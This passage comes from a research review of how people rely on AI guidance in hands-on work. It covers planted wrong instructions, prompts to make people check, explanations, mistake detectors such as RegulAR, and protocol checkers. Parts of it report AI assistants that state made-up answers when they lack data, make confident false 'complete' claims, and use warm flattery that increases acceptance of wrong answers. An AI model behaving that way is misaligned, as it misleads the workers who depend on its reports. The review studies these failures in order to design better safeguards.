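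In the round that mixed correct, false and irrelevant labels, players needed 17.9 turns. This round is the closest to using a real assistant, which is seldom wrong all the time. Anspach found no significant difference between it and the rounds with only false or only irrelevant labels, but the group was too small to show that the rounds had the same effect. Some players found the mixture useful because they could rely on part of it, while one said it was a strain to remember which labels were accurate.

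Showing people two sources that disagree can also reveal a possible error. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars* (de Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues, 2026), two versions of the same advisor gave step-by-step instructions for a task and contradicted each other at some steps. One version was a volumetric avatar, which reproduces a person in three dimensions, and the other was a detailed computer-generated character.

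The type of avatar made no detectable difference to trust or to the sense that someone was present. People switched between the two advisors and followed a mixture of their instructions, which the researchers attribute largely to time pressure and competition for attention. Some people using the X-ray view had said that realistic suggestions were more convincing, but this experiment cannot test that properly because both avatars were lifelike.

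When two assistants contradict each other, a technician can tell that something is wrong but may not know which instruction to reject. If one tells her to close valve 12 and the other valve 21, she still needs the isolation plan. If both assistants use the same faulty plan, they may give her the same wrong instruction.

### Which wrong instructions people catch

People seem most likely to reject a false statement when the truth is easy to see or has just been in view, as with the playing cards. On the mixing rig, where people could check the correct instruction at a glance, they avoided 61% of the planted errors. With the X-ray view, where the evidence was visible but hard to judge, they avoided about half of the wrong suggestions. These percentages come from very different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

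Avoiding an error is also different from catching it. Because the mixing assistant answered on request, a person could have read a step in the manual and never acted on the assistant's version. Rejc notes that people who did the right thing may not have been aware of the error. They would look as safe as someone who had compared the two versions, but might behave differently without a manual.

Guidance can have wrong content, misplaced graphics, wrong estimates of progress or wrong timing. These experiments mostly test wrong content. The wrong pump number also sent people to the wrong object, as a misplaced graphic can, but the error was in the words. None of the mixing, coffee and card experiments deliberately tested the other three faults, so it is unclear how often a technician would notice them.

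The third task on the mixing rig gives slight evidence about what happens when guidance does not match the actual state of the work. The assistant and the manual were both correct, but the researchers had arranged the rig differently from the starting point in the instructions. Participants had to notice this and correct it before continuing. Even the seven people who had followed no planted errors got 12.5% of the substeps wrong in this task, compared with about 6% in the first. The third task was harder overall, so the mismatch may not be the cause. Still, participants could not have found the mismatch by comparing the assistant's instructions with the manual, because the two agreed.

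The error rates in these experiments were also high. The mixing assistant was wrong on three of its first 16 substeps, and the coffee AI on three of every eight suggestions. Frequent errors give researchers more to study, but also give participants more chances to become suspicious. In Skitka's flight task, where wrong directives were much rarer, the students followed about 65% of the wrong ones. The tasks differed too much to show whether the lower error rate made people less careful, but it would be risky to assume the technician would catch a rare error as often as people caught frequent ones.

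### How much the overlay itself matters

Only Liu and colleagues compared an overlay with another display while the guidance was sometimes wrong. Their result supports caution about overlays that show hidden things and make them hard to judge, but it does not show that drawing an instruction on a visible object makes people more likely to obey it. Everyone in the mixing and card experiments used the same kind of headset display, and both avatars appeared in the same mixed-reality scene, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of an overlay from the effect of the advice.

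An experiment that could do this for hands-on work would have to be much larger. Suppose people follow 39% of planted errors when the instructions are on a tablet, as they did on the mixing rig, and 59% when the instructions appear as an overlay. If each person received three wrong instructions and people varied as much as Rejc's participants did, the study would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person more errors would reduce that number only slightly, because someone who follows one wrong instruction is likely to follow the next, while catching one may lead a person to start checking everything.

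## Trials of ways to make people check

Wrong instructions lowered people's trust in the mixing assistant for the rest of the session, but a plant would not deliberately mislead its technicians to keep them wary. Designers need other ways to encourage checking, such as asking questions, holding back the answer, showing sources or changing how the assistant talks. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on people at a computer.

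*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who used AI advice to get something done. It distinguishes scepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured the other two. So when a method reduces reliance on wrong answers, it is often unclear whether people checked more or just trusted the AI less. The difference matters for a technician because distrusting everything the AI says would also make her ignore good instructions.

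### Questions during the task

In *From Following to Understanding*, 16 novices wore an Apple Vision Pro while they made pour-over coffee and wired two LEDs on a breadboard, a plastic board for building circuits without solder. The headset showed each step in white text. During one of each person's two tasks, it also showed a short question in yellow text for more than half of the steps, three seconds after the step appeared. The questions challenged an assumption, asked how the step would affect the result, or suggested a different scenario.

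The researchers had chosen these three types after trying eleven with nine other people. Most of the nine found pauses for reflection intrusive, and one called them "a bit bossy". They often ignored questions about whether they had understood, because they saw no point in answering.

With the questions, people scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on a quiz about the task and opened extra information about two-thirds more often. The paper reports that 94.8% succeeded at the task with the questions and 68.8% without. The first figure is probably a typo for 93.8%, or 15 out of 16 people, because no share of 16 comes to 94.8%. The second figure is 11 out of 16, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

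Most people said the questions were neither a burden nor a distraction, and workload ratings did not clearly change. A few people thought the questions slowed them slightly, but the researchers did not measure time, because participants were describing their thoughts aloud as they worked.

People rated their understanding of the circuit task lower with the questions, at 3 out of 5 compared with 4. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but it used a test for paired scores even though different people did the circuit task with and without the questions. A test for separate groups gives about a 10% chance of a gap this large if the questions had no effect. If the gap is real, it might be useful, because people who know what they don't understand have a reason to check.

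The experiment did not show that better understanding helps people catch errors, because all the instructions were correct. Despite their scepticism about language models, participants rated their trust in the headset instructions at 4.9 out of 5 for the coffee task and 4.5 for the circuit task. Two said they never doubted the instructions until they failed the task. The extra information came from the same system as the instructions, so reading it was not an independent check.

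Understanding would probably help with some errors more than others. A technician who knows that draining removes trapped pressure might notice that the draining step is missing, but she could not tell from general knowledge whether the switch for her pump is number 3 or number 4. A model that leaves out the draining step is also unlikely to generate a question about it, so the plant's engineers would have to write the important questions themselves.

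Some questions could cause harm. Asking "Is this step really necessary?" is reasonable when someone is fussing over the temperature of coffee water, but it could encourage a hurried technician to skip draining.

Some evidence from desk tasks suggests that reflection can reduce overreliance. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection led people to accept fewer wrong predictions about diabetes. The explanations may have caused part of this reduction.

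### Making people answer first

People can easily ignore a question under an instruction, but cognitive forcing makes them stop and think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied several versions with people making decisions about nutrition. One version delayed the AI's suggestion, another let people choose whether to see it, and another made them give their own answer first. According to Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, making people answer first reduced overreliance more than showing them an explanation did, and also lowered their trust in the AI.

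Spillner and colleagues tested this two-step workflow themselves and got the opposite result. They asked 298 people online to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 students, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student, and four were wrong. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others answered first, then saw the prediction and made a final choice.

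People in the two-step group, who answered first, were significantly more likely to accept a wrong prediction, with odds about 1.6 times as high. The abstract reports only that the experiment found no evidence that the two-step workflow reduces overreliance. The overall scores imply that participants accepted about half of the wrong predictions, so the rates were very roughly 55% with the two-step workflow and 45% without it. The two-step group also took 16.4 minutes on average instead of 13.8, or about 10 seconds more per student.

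Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought hard about a student were more open to the AI's suggestion. It is also possible that seeing the AI make the same mistake made people more certain of their wrong guesses. People in the two-step group were right only 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and with just two possible answers, a wrong guess would often match a wrong prediction. The use of explanations doesn't account for the conflict with Buçinca and colleagues' findings, since the increase appeared with and without explanations.

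Expertise might explain some of it. Spillner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first. Experts have good answers of their own to defend. But in the student experiment, people who said they knew the subject well were no better at rejecting wrong predictions, which counts against this explanation.

Both experiments were desk tasks in which people judged a case they could see in full. An experienced technician could likewise say which valve she would close before the assistant highlights one. But someone new to the pump would be guessing, and would have little reason to stick with her guess if the assistant disagreed.

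It would make more sense to ask the novice for an observation. As a simple hold point, the system could require her to read out the pressure gauge before it shows "undo the bolts". She doesn't need to know the procedure, and the reading comes from the pipe instead of the assistant. An extra 10 seconds would be reasonable before a step she can't reverse, but annoying on every screw. None of these experiments tested this version.

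Researchers have also tried less drastic ways to make people choose for themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. This avoided the imbalance, but their accuracy was 25 points lower than the first group's on questions the AI had got right. Hiding the AI's answer from a technician could similarly make her slower or less accurate when the assistant is correct, which is most of the time.

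Splitting a task into steps also leaves people with smaller decisions to get right. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) had people check facts in a series of steps and found that the method depended on precise decisions at the intermediate steps.

A more selective approach is to interrupt people only when the AI is more likely to be wrong than they are. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested three ways of using estimates of who is more likely to be wrong, and they reduced overtrust without making people reject good advice. In hands-on work, a technician's own ability would be hard to estimate, especially on her first job.

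### Explanations

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people weigh the evidence themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) contrasts it with methods that help people judge how reliable the AI is, such as explanations and statements of certainty. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

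Explanations can also be wrong when the advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings in photographs. Each person classified 12 buildings with one of four kinds of help, and then six more alone. The AI's answers were always correct, but some explanations attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong style. Afterwards, people described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

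| Help with the 12 buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

According to the abstract, incorrect explanations impaired people's procedural knowledge (their ability to do the task), but the experiment's direct test does not support this. When working alone, people who had read incorrect explanations did worse than those who had read correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group that had read incorrect explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers, and scored 11 points higher than they had at the start.

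The claim appears to rest on how far their scores fell once the help ended. But copying the AI guaranteed a correct answer, so scores could fall further for everyone who had an AI than for people without one. The drop was almost the same for people who had seen no explanations.

There is better evidence that incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning. People who read them described the styles less accurately than people who saw only the answers. They also made more mistakes with the AI's help than people who read correct explanations. The AI's answers were always right, so people made each of those mistakes by going against correct advice.

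A technician could learn a false lesson in the same way. Suppose the assistant correctly tells her to drain the pipe, but says this keeps the floor dry. She would do this job safely but might skip draining the next time she worked above a floor drain. The architecture experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject bad instructions, because it included no bad instructions.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues which found that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the advice easier to verify, as the cost-benefit rule for checking predicts. For example, "Close valve 12 to isolate the pump" gives a technician a reason but nothing new to look at, while "Close valve 12, on the inlet side; its tag is under the wheel" shows her where to find evidence. This finding should transfer to hands-on work better than most, because someone holding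 a wrench has even less time for an explanation that doesn't help her check.

### Sources within reach

Citing a source also makes checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues found that visible sources and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. They consider these among the more reliable methods, though the evidence comes mostly from people reading answers on a screen.

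People still have to decide to check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the page. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A button beside the answer opened a web search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which sites people visited.

Whether people checked depended largely on personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked wrong and correct chatbot answers, so the search button did little to direct checking to the wrong ones.

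When the chatbot was wrong, visiting more websites did not clearly make people more accurate either. The researchers deliberately chose questions with confusing or conflicting search results, so this result may understate how much a good manual would help. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but not clearly more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which is weak support for using a second assistant to catch the first one's mistakes.

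A link is even less useful to someone wearing wet gloves. Some people who check every answer at a desk would probably stop if they had to put down their tools each time. A headset can partly solve this by showing the relevant line of the manual next to the instruction. But the mixing assistant had the manual page beside its chat window, and people still followed 39% of the planted errors. Making the source part of the action might work better. For instance, the headset could give the valve's tag number and let the technician find it, instead of drawing a ring around the valve.

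### Warnings and stated uncertainty

The easiest measure to add is a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that such warnings work. In one experiment, medical students accepted an AI's diagnostic advice about as readily with the standard ChatGPT warning as without it. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

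Giving people specific information about the AI seems more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them detect its errors in three kinds of task. *First Impressions* reports that showing an AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust in it when they estimated house prices.

People are not necessarily good at working out where an AI is weak. In the search experiment, those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong, so they avoided some wrong answers but also rejected some correct ones. Feeling familiar with the topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

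These were all desk tasks, but the difference between general and specific warnings should also apply to hands-on work. The technician can't learn what to check from a general notice on the headset's start screen, but if she reads "This system often confuses identical pumps", she knows to read the tag. A percentage is harder to use, because she can't tell from "82% sure" whether the doubt concerns the pump, the valve or the step, and she would look in a different place for each.

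### A friendly voice

Half the people in the search experiment used a warm chatbot, and the rest used a neutral one that gave the same facts. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, the odds that people chose it were about twice as high with the warm version.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth amplifies overreliance. However, the estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, although in that case it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without affecting their ability to tell good answers from bad. It also had no clear effect on how often they visited other sources.

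The warm style also did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. A technician often has fewer wrong options. If the assistant tells her to undo the bolts while they are under pressure, refusing is enough to keep her safe, so a style that makes her more likely to agree could matter more than it did in the quiz.

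Spoken repair instructions have no exact equivalent of emojis or praise for the question, so the effect may not be the same size there. Praise that includes a claim about the work is a more specific concern. "Perfect, that valve's closed!" encourages the technician and also tells her that the valve is closed. If the camera showed only her hand on the wheel, that claim is a guess, and the cheerful tone hides the uncertainty.

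### When the assistant cannot see the work

An assistant for hands-on work will often lack the evidence it needs, for example when a hand blocks the camera or the important part is inside a closed pipe. The assistant needs to tell the person doing the work that it is uncertain, rather than only noting this in its own record.

Blanchard and colleagues include research by Kaate and colleagues on simulated customers that made up answers to questions they had no data for. They report that telling people outright that no data exist can change what they do, but that a deployed assistant is unlikely to say this unprompted, so designers would have to build it in. The suggested wordings below apply the findings on specific warnings and easier checks to the pump job, but these experiments did not test them.

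| Situation | Less useful | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| The camera did not see the valve close | "Valve 12 should be closed now. Undo the bolts." | "I didn't see valve 12 close. What does the gauge between the valves read?" |
| Two identical pumps are in view | "I'm fairly sure it's this one." | "There are two pumps like this. Find the one tagged P-204." |
| The system has lost track of the step | "Great, let's keep going!" | "I've lost track. Which step did you finish last?" |
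| The procedure gives no torque for this pump | "These bolts are usually quite tight." | "I don't have the torque for this model. Look it up before you tighten anything." |

Each of the more useful messages names the missing information and asks for something that could supply it, without also giving the next instruction. In the headset experiment, 13 of the 16 participants said that clear instructions led them to carry out steps automatically, so a technician who received a doubt followed by "undo the bolts" would probably follow the instruction despite the doubt. The doubt should also be given in both speech and text, so that the technician hears it while looking at the flange and can read it afterwards.

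The question about the last finished step is the weakest of the four because it relies on the technician's memory. She may believe she closed a valve she only touched. For an important step, the assistant should ask her to look at the valve or gauge again.

If the assistant expresses doubt about every screw, these messages will become another general warning that the technician learns to ignore, and she may be right to ignore them when a mistake takes only a minute to fix. If it expresses doubt only occasionally, she may take its silence as approval, even when the camera can't see what she is doing. A small indicator could show whether the part is in view without interrupting her, though it would also add clutter.

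Careful wording doesn't help when the system is confident but wrong. If it classified an open valve as closed, as confidently as the Meta assistant misjudged the sauce, its wording would not warn the technician. The system should therefore ask for the gauge reading every time before the technician undoes the bolts, however high its confidence.

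## Tests of AI systems that watch for mistakes

An assistant that asks a technician for a gauge reading leaves the checking to her. Designers also want it to watch her through the camera and alert her to mistakes. The software has to recognize objects and hand movements, estimate which step she has reached, and compare her work with the procedure. If they differ, it has to decide whether to interrupt her.

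The comparison is hard because, as *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) points out, you can't tell whether an action is correct just from how it looks. Turning a valve wheel looks the same whether or not it is time to turn it. *Predictive Task Guidance with Artificial Intelligence in Augmented Reality* (Rheault, Arya and colleagues, 2024) describes a headset system that predicts the task, the current step and any errors, then updates the instructions automatically.

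Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis (2025), in *Visualizing a Digital Twin for Operators in High-Mix Low-Volume Manufacturing*, describe a system that tracks progress through an assembly by the position of the worker's hands and inspects the result in separate steps, using camera images. Separate inspection is sensible, because a hand on a valve wheel doesn't show that the valve is shut. When six factory operators tried the interface, a researcher secretly did the tracking, so the trial didn't measure the system's accuracy. Some operators hesitated to move to the next step themselves, even though the researchers had told them that the automatic tracking was imperfect.

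### How RegulAR decides that something is wrong

*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UIST conference on user interfaces, describes an assistant for Meta's Quest 3 headset. Before work starts, OpenAI's GPT-5 turns the written instructions into a dependency graph, which shows which steps must come before others. Each step contains one or more actions, such as adding flour to a mug. Actions within a step can usually happen in any order, but they become available only when the steps they depend on are complete. In the pump job, the technician could close the two valves in either order, but "undo the flange bolts" would stay unavailable until she had drained the pipe and read the gauge.

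Every five seconds, the system sends a small Gemini model a few recent camera frames and the current state of the graph. The model names the action and reports whether it is in progress, complete or wrong. The software rejects reports that make no sense given the graph, such as a finished action becoming unfinished for no reason.

RegulAR checks for four types of error. It uses the graph to infer an omission when someone starts an action that isn't available yet. The model identifies the other three from the images. A modification is an action done another way, such as stirring with a spoon instead of a fork. An addition is an action that isn't in the graph, and a slip is an intended action with the wrong result, such as pouring a liquid into the wrong container.

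The system then estimates how much the error matters for the rest of the job. It gives each affected action $a$ an importance

$$\phi(a) = 0.5\,\frac{D(a)}{D_{\max}} + 0.5\,\frac{T(a)}{T_{\max}}$$

where $D(a)$ is the number of later actions that depend on it and $T(a)$ is its distance from the end of the task. It multiplies the importance by a risk rating $\rho(a)$ and combines the results into an impact score:

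$$I = 1 - \prod_a \bigl(1 - \phi(a)\rho(a)\bigr)$$

Suppose the pump job has seven actions, done in order: lock off the power, close the valves, drain the pipe, read the gauge, undo the bolts, swap the pump and put everything back. The technician puts her wrench on a bolt without draining the pipe or reading the gauge. If we count distance in actions, draining has an importance of 0.69 and reading the gauge 0.54. With invented risk ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, the impact is 0.78, which is high.

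The same formula underrates mistakes at the end of a job because it measures disruption to the remaining steps, which is a poor substitute for harm. If she leaves the new pump's bolts loose in the last action, the impact can't exceed 0.07, even with a risk rating of 1, because no later action depends on it. The joint may still burst open when the water comes back on.

The graph floats in the wearer's view at one of three levels of transparency, and is more solid when the impact is higher, which makes the warning more noticeable. The message explains what happened, why it matters and how to recover. For the spoon, RegulAR only suggested that a fork would mix in more air. When someone put cocoa powder in scrambled eggs, it told them to start again from cracking the eggs.

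### The comparison with a model alone

Twelve people each made microwave scrambled eggs and a scented candle, using RegulAR for one task and a baseline for the other. The baseline had the same Gemini model, instructions, camera and five-second cycle, but no graph. To provoke mistakes, the researchers left out some ingredients and supplied misleading ones, such as cocoa powder instead of pepper.

People rated RegulAR higher for helping them recognize errors (6.08 out of 7, compared with 4.00) and understand the consequences (6.25, compared with 3.92). Ratings of workload and disruption did not clearly differ. These scores show that people felt they understood more, but the researchers did not quiz them to check. Participants could also see that only one version had a graph, which may have influenced their ratings. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have stronger evidence that people felt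 supported than that people recovered better.

The logs separately measure what each system detected. The numbers of errors caught below are calculated from the published recall rates. Recall is the share of real errors that a system detects.

| Type of error | RegulAR: caught | RegulAR: false alarms | Baseline: caught | Baseline: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 16 of 21 | 5 | 12 of 18 | 45 |
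| Slip | 5 of 7 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Modification | 47 of 59 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 15 |
| Addition | 20 of 22 | 10 | 16 of 16 | 17 |
| All | 88 of 109 | 26 | 52 of 72 | 81 |

RegulAR caught 81% of the errors and the baseline 72%. They differed more in false alarms, with about 77% of RegulAR's error reports correct, compared with 39% of the baseline's. Without a graph, the model often mistook a harmless change of order for a missed step. The evaluation excluded errors where the system had misidentified the action, so both detection rates may be too high, especially the baseline's, since it identified only 69% of actions correctly.

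RegulAR recognized far more completed actions than the baseline, but it also reported 18 completions that had not happened, compared with the baseline's two. About 18% of its "complete" reports were false, compared with 8% for the baseline. This matters for the pump job because a false "complete" can unlock the next action, and the graph would then support the instruction to undo the bolts.

Six participants said that RegulAR's warnings sometimes came too late to help. The baseline system caused a commission error when it kept suggesting that one participant add milk after they had already done so, and their eggs came out watery.

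### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a technician makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 steps, and a detector catches 90% of mistakes but wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. It raises 18 real alarms, plus 49 false ones from the 980 correct steps. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real.

Catching all 20 mistakes would raise the share of flags that mark real mistakes to only 29%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 65%, even though the detector would still miss two mistakes.

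A flagged step is still worth checking, because its chance of containing a mistake is 27%, compared with about 0.2% for an unflagged step. With the same 30-second check and 10-minute loss as in the earlier example, checking a flagged step saves, on average, nearly five times as much time as it takes. But almost three out of four interruptions to the technician are false alarms. Chen cites research in which false or repeated alerts made people less likely to act on the next one.

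If she came to act on alarms only as often as they were real, she would respond to about five of the 18 real alarms. A detector that caught 90% of mistakes in a test would then prevent about a quarter of them on the job. This response rate is an assumption, and she might well respond more often before a dangerous step.

The detector gives no alert on 933 steps, two of which contain mistakes. Someone who has stopped checking for mistakes may miss both, as the students in Skitka's study often missed events that their aid failed to announce.

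The share of real alarms also depends on how often people make mistakes. RegulAR's users made about nine mistakes per task, partly because of the misleading ingredients. If experienced workers made a tenth as many and the number of false alarms stayed the same, the share of RegulAR's alarms that were real would fall from 77% to about 25%.

### Benchmarks for live mistake detection

HoloAssist, a 2023 dataset, contains recordings of human instructors guiding people through hands-on tasks. The instructors stepped in immediately when someone made a critical mistake. Newer benchmarks test whether a model could do the instructor's job. Using GuideMe, a benchmark that reuses 1,671 HoloAssist videos, Liu and colleagues found that multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, gave instructions reasonably well but consistently failed to detect and correct errors.

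By default, GuideMe tests a model at equal numbers of moments when it should speak and when it should stay silent. In a real job, silence is right far more often, so a larger share of the same model's alerts would be false alarms. Chen calculated that a system that never spoke would match or beat 11 of the 13 main timing results on the benchmark.

Chen then built a timer that ignored the video. It raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declared the step complete at 30 seconds. The table compares the timer with models on Ego-MC-Bench and on QICD, a cooking benchmark. A correct step counts as confirmed if the system reports it complete within 15 seconds of its actual end, without raising a false alarm during the step. The F1 score (at most 1) combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of mistakes caught.

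| System | Ego-MC-Bench: correct steps confirmed | Ego-MC-Bench: mistake F1 | QICD: correct steps confirmed | QICD: mistake F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 0% | 0.373 | 0% | 0.316 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.7% | 0.18 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.9% | 0.324 | 23.9% | 0.189 |
| Chen's trained model | 59.0% | 0.246 | 40.8% | 0.247 |

The timer would be useless as an assistant because it confirms nothing in time. But its mistake score was higher than any score others had published on Ego-MC-Bench, so a good score on that benchmark doesn't show that a model can see mistakes. Frequent mistakes raise the timer's score, and half the steps in the QICD test contain one, compared with 2% in the alarm example.

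Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, raised a false alarm during 53% of the correct steps in QICD. The protocol requires a verdict from the model every five seconds, so a one-minute step gets 12 checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of correct one-minute steps would contain at least one. Checks of the same scene aren't independent, but a low error rate per check can still cause frequent interruptions.

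Chen's own model learned from pairs of moments in the same recording, each the same length of time after a step began. The assistant should speak at one moment and stay silent at the other, so elapsed time alone could not distinguish them. Adding these pairs cut the share of checks with a false alarm from 18% to 7%. The model had only two billion parameters, which suggests that suitable training can matter more than size. It still failed to confirm most of the correct steps in QICD.

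In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many mistakes a system catches at a fixed number of false alarms. Their small specialist model records what the person did, including mistakes, separately from how far the procedure has correctly advanced. They compared it with three rules that used only timing or position in the procedure.

| False alarms allowed per minute | Cooking (CaptainCook4D): PROVIA caught | Cooking: best blind rule caught | Mixed tasks (HoloAssist): PROVIA caught | Mixed tasks: best blind rule caught |
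|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 84% | 83% | 21% | 14% |

The 84% for cooking is only slightly better than the result from a rule that uses no camera. HoloAssist is probably closer to ordinary skilled work, because only about 5% of its steps contain a mistake, compared with 32% in the cooking videos. At one false alarm per minute of correct work, PROVIA would catch a fifth of the mistakes. On a third dataset, of assembly work, it did not beat the rules that use no camera.

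Of the mistakes PROVIA caught at its middle setting, it detected 82% in cooking and 89% in HoloAssist before the next step, with median delays of 9.3 and 0.5 seconds. But Wen and colleagues measured these delays from the end of the mistake, when the technician has already undone the bolts. *DIVE* (2026), another benchmark, uses a stricter reference point, the earliest moment at which the mistake becomes visible, which for the pump might be when she puts the wrench on the bolt. RegulAR's five-second cycle alone would add an average delay of 2.5 seconds after that point.

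### What a camera cannot see

Some mistakes never become visible, and a better vision model can't recover information that the images don't contain. Ye and colleagues give temperature as an example of a state that RegulAR can observe only indirectly, and say that its five-second cycle may also miss brief actions.

| Fault | What an ordinary camera sees | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
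| A bolt at the wrong torque | A bolt in place and a wrench turning | A reading from a torque wrench |
| A solution at the wrong temperature | A liquid in a beaker | A thermometer in the liquid |
| The wrong clear liquid in a tube | A clear liquid | The source bottle's label, or a chemical test if the label may be wrong |
| Pressure trapped in a pipe | A closed pipe | A gauge on that section |
| A twisted gasket inside a joint | The outside of the flange | A look before closing the joint, or a pressure test |

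When a fault isn't visible, the camera can often see an instrument that measures it. Reading a thermometer, for example, is easier than guessing a temperature from steam. But the instrument has to be in the right place and in view. Some faults also happen before the recording starts, so a video of someone pouring from a labelled bottle can't show that an earlier user refilled it with something else.

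Laboratory work involves many such hidden states. LabOS is a system that watches this work and assists the scientist. *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026) cites it as "The AI-XR co-scientist that sees and works with humans", where XR (extended reality) includes augmented and virtual reality. APEX, a similar system for cleanrooms in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), shows live procedures, progress reports and error prompts through a headset. Such systems could help with the lapses of memory and attention that scientists describe in *Beyond the Desk* (2026). They could detect a skipped tube, but they would need a label or another sensor to distinguish between two clear liquids.

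### Checking the procedure before work starts

A system also can't find errors in its own reference procedure by watching the work. If GPT-5 left draining out of the graph, RegulAR would not flag an error when the technician went straight to the bolts, because the guidance and the checks would both lack that step. In a check of ten generated graphs, an average of 3.3% of the dependencies and 5.2% of the actions contained errors.

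*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), released in October, presents a system that looks for faults in laboratory protocols before a person or machine carries them out. A language model marks suspicious passages and proposes the smallest repair it can. The system then checks whether the repair fixes the fault without changing anything else, and tries again if not, up to 12 times. It records the evidence for each change and leaves a person to resolve any ambiguities it can't.

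The researchers tested it on 2,000 protocols in which they had planted a defect, and on 259 real errors from protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. The results are for the version that had also learned from earlier repairs.

| Defect | Type of defect identified | Repair score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Vague operation or amount | 64.2% | 35.3 |
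| Wrong setting or reagent | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Real errors by student teams | 76.8% | 55.5 |

LabCompiler nearly always detected that a step was missing but often failed to restore the right one. Its repairs of missing steps scored 44.4 on average, below the half marks given for a partly correct repair. Contradictions were easier to repair, probably because the correct value was often elsewhere in the protocol. A laboratory can use LabCompiler more safely by having it flag possible errors in a protocol and letting someone who knows the experiment make the changes.

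Two language models scored the repairs, and experts scored 30% of the responses to see whether they agreed with the models. Nobody carried out the repaired protocols in a wet lab. Every test protocol contained a defect, so the results don't show how often LabCompiler would raise a false alarm about a sound one. If few protocols in a laboratory have serious defects, most of LabCompiler's queries could be false alarms, for the same reason that most of the technician's alarms were false.

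Simpler automatic checks can confirm that a procedure is well formed, but they can't ensure that it makes sense. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested an AI agent that writes protocols for automated laboratories. Its software checks, for example, that every device exists and every setting is within its limits. In simulated laboratories, 63 of 65 protocols were correct at the first attempt. One of the two failures mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. A pump procedure could likewise have valid valve numbers and correct torques but omit the draining step.

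## Reports from workplaces, laboratories and daily use

In most experiments on AI guidance, people did a short task in a quiet room with a researcher nearby. A technician replacing a pump works among noise and interruptions and has to deal with the consequences of any mistake. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) warns that estimates of AR's benefits come mostly from small laboratory studies, and that few studies report the output of a whole production line or whether skills last. It also notes that AR improves speed and confidence more reliably than factual knowledge. Workers who gain confidence without gaining knowledge are poorly prepared to spot a wrong instruction.

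### Classroom and shop floor

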